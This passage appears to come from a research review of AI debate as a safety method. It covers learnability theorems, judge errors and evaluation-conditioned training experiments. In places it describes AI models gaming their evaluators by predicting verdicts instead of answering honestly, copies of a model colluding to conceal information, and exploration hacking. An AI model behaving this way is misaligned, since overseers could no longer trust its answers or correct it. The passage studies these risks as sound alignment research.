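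Buhl and colleagues do not think this sketch can yet support a strong safety argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a wider objection to this kind of work. In industries where failures kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment research has tended to produce a justification after the system exists. The debate sketch partly addresses this objection because it includes continued training and checking of the agent during use, but it identifies hazards in much less detail than those industries would expect.

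### Debaters that stop opposing each other

Training can miss the best arguments even when no model is deliberately holding back. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. In the paper's model, the debaters face one question after another. They learn each verdict but never the true answer, and they do not know in advance what will convince the judge.

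One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. One argument is decisive and leads the judge to the true answer whatever the opponent replies. The other is weak, and if the proposer uses it, the judge accepts the opponent's reply. The proposer does not know which argument is which. It picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while it wins, and tries another combination when it loses.

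If the opponent always contradicts the proposer, the only winning combination is the right answer with the decisive argument. The proposer tries 1.5 losing combinations on average before finding it. But if the opponent agrees with whatever the proposer claims, a wrong answer with the weak argument wins. The proposer starts with that combination one time in four. Because it wins, the proposer keeps giving the wrong answer and never tries the decisive argument.

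An opponent could behave this way because of how its developers define success. If they count every lost round, the opponent's worst case is to lose them all, since the proposer may always be right. Nothing the opponent does can improve that worst case, so agreeing looks as good as arguing. Lechner and colleagues would instead count regret, meaning only the rounds that the opponent could have won. A wrong answer then always costs someone. Either the judge rejects it and the proposer loses, or the judge accepts it and the opponent has missed a chance to refute it. So

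wrong answers ≤ proposer's regret + opponent's regret.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards average results, so an opponent that sometimes argued back would learn that doing so increases its reward. An opponent might never try this because of bad luck, exploration hacking or a blind spot it shares with the proposer, and then it would not learn to argue back. If the two are copies of the same model and neither can recognise a fault, changing how wins are counted will not make the opponent point it out.

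Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem in which debaters who minimise their own regret can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the answer make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters both aim to find the right answer, whereas two copies of a model that is concealing information might cooperate to conceal it.

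### Judges who are wrong in a pattern

In the same framework, a few wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the hardest series of questions can force on the best cooperating debaters when the judge is perfect, and let *k* be the number of rounds the judge gets wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that, on some problems, every way of learning leads to a number of mistakes proportional to

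*k* × *d*.

They also give a strategy that makes at most 16 × *k* × *d* mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, the number of mistakes grows roughly with *k* alone. With *d* = 10 and 100 wrong labels (*k* = 100), an ordinary learner might make somewhat more than 100 mistakes, and debaters closer to 1,000. The debaters never see a true answer, which probably makes it hard for them to notice a wrong verdict.

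The theorem covers the worst case, in which wrong verdicts come at the most damaging moments. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones, such as those from cognitive biases or appeals to emotion. They think getting reliable human judgments will be among the hardest parts of their safety case. Researchers could measure people's errors in trial debates about mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results might not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

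Friedl and colleagues' theorems about imperfect evaluators suggest that more accurate verdicts would reduce the problem without removing it. This is an inference, because the theorems aren't specific to debate. In the earlier example, evaluators mislabelled 20 of 1,000 cases in a predictable pattern. If debate corrected 16 of those labels, a model that always tells the truth would score 996 instead of 980, but training would still favour a model that predicts the verdicts and scores 1,000.

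If debate corrected all 20, the two models would tie, and the model that predicts verdicts would be wrong only on later questions where debate fails, such as those with obfuscated arguments. The theorem about predictable mistakes assumes that an answer affects only its score, so it applies most naturally if the whole debate, including the opponent's replies, counts as part of the scoring.

Debate might still make the honest model more likely. A model that simulates an unaided judge only needs to predict how the evidence looks to the judge. To predict the verdict of a debate, it must also work out what an informed opponent would reveal, which may take much the same knowledge as answering honestly. If so, simulating the judge would be little easier than answering honestly. This too is an inference, and it depends on opponents who reveal what they know.

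*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even a correct verdict does not determine what else a debater conveys by choosing which true statements to make.

### Telling the model how good the judge was

Harris and colleagues accept that some errors in the feedback will remain. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training example describes the evaluator who scored it, and the developers later ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would prefer. In the experiment with addition problems, this reduced false agreement with the user on average. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the scores, the model accepted 47.6% of wrong answers, about as many as with no descriptions. The improvement therefore came from the content of the descriptions rather than the extra text.

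They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles about politics. Each article took one of four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and its prompt included a description naming the viewpoint. None of the articles was neutral. They then asked the model for unbiased writing on new topics, using a description that had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5, the grading model, rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

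Llama had scored 82.0% before this training, although it also refused more requests. The method therefore limited how much the biased articles weakened an ability Llama already had. Eliciting knowledge that no evaluator has been able to check is a harder task.

Developers could try the same idea with debate, though Harris and colleagues did not. They could record whether a judge reached each verdict alone, after one critique, or after a long debate between strong models, and then ask the model for the answer that would survive a better debate than any in the training data. The model might report what it knows, or it might give the answer it expects to be hardest to refute. To tell which it was doing, researchers would need questions whose answers they know but on which even the best debates in training led to the wrong verdict.
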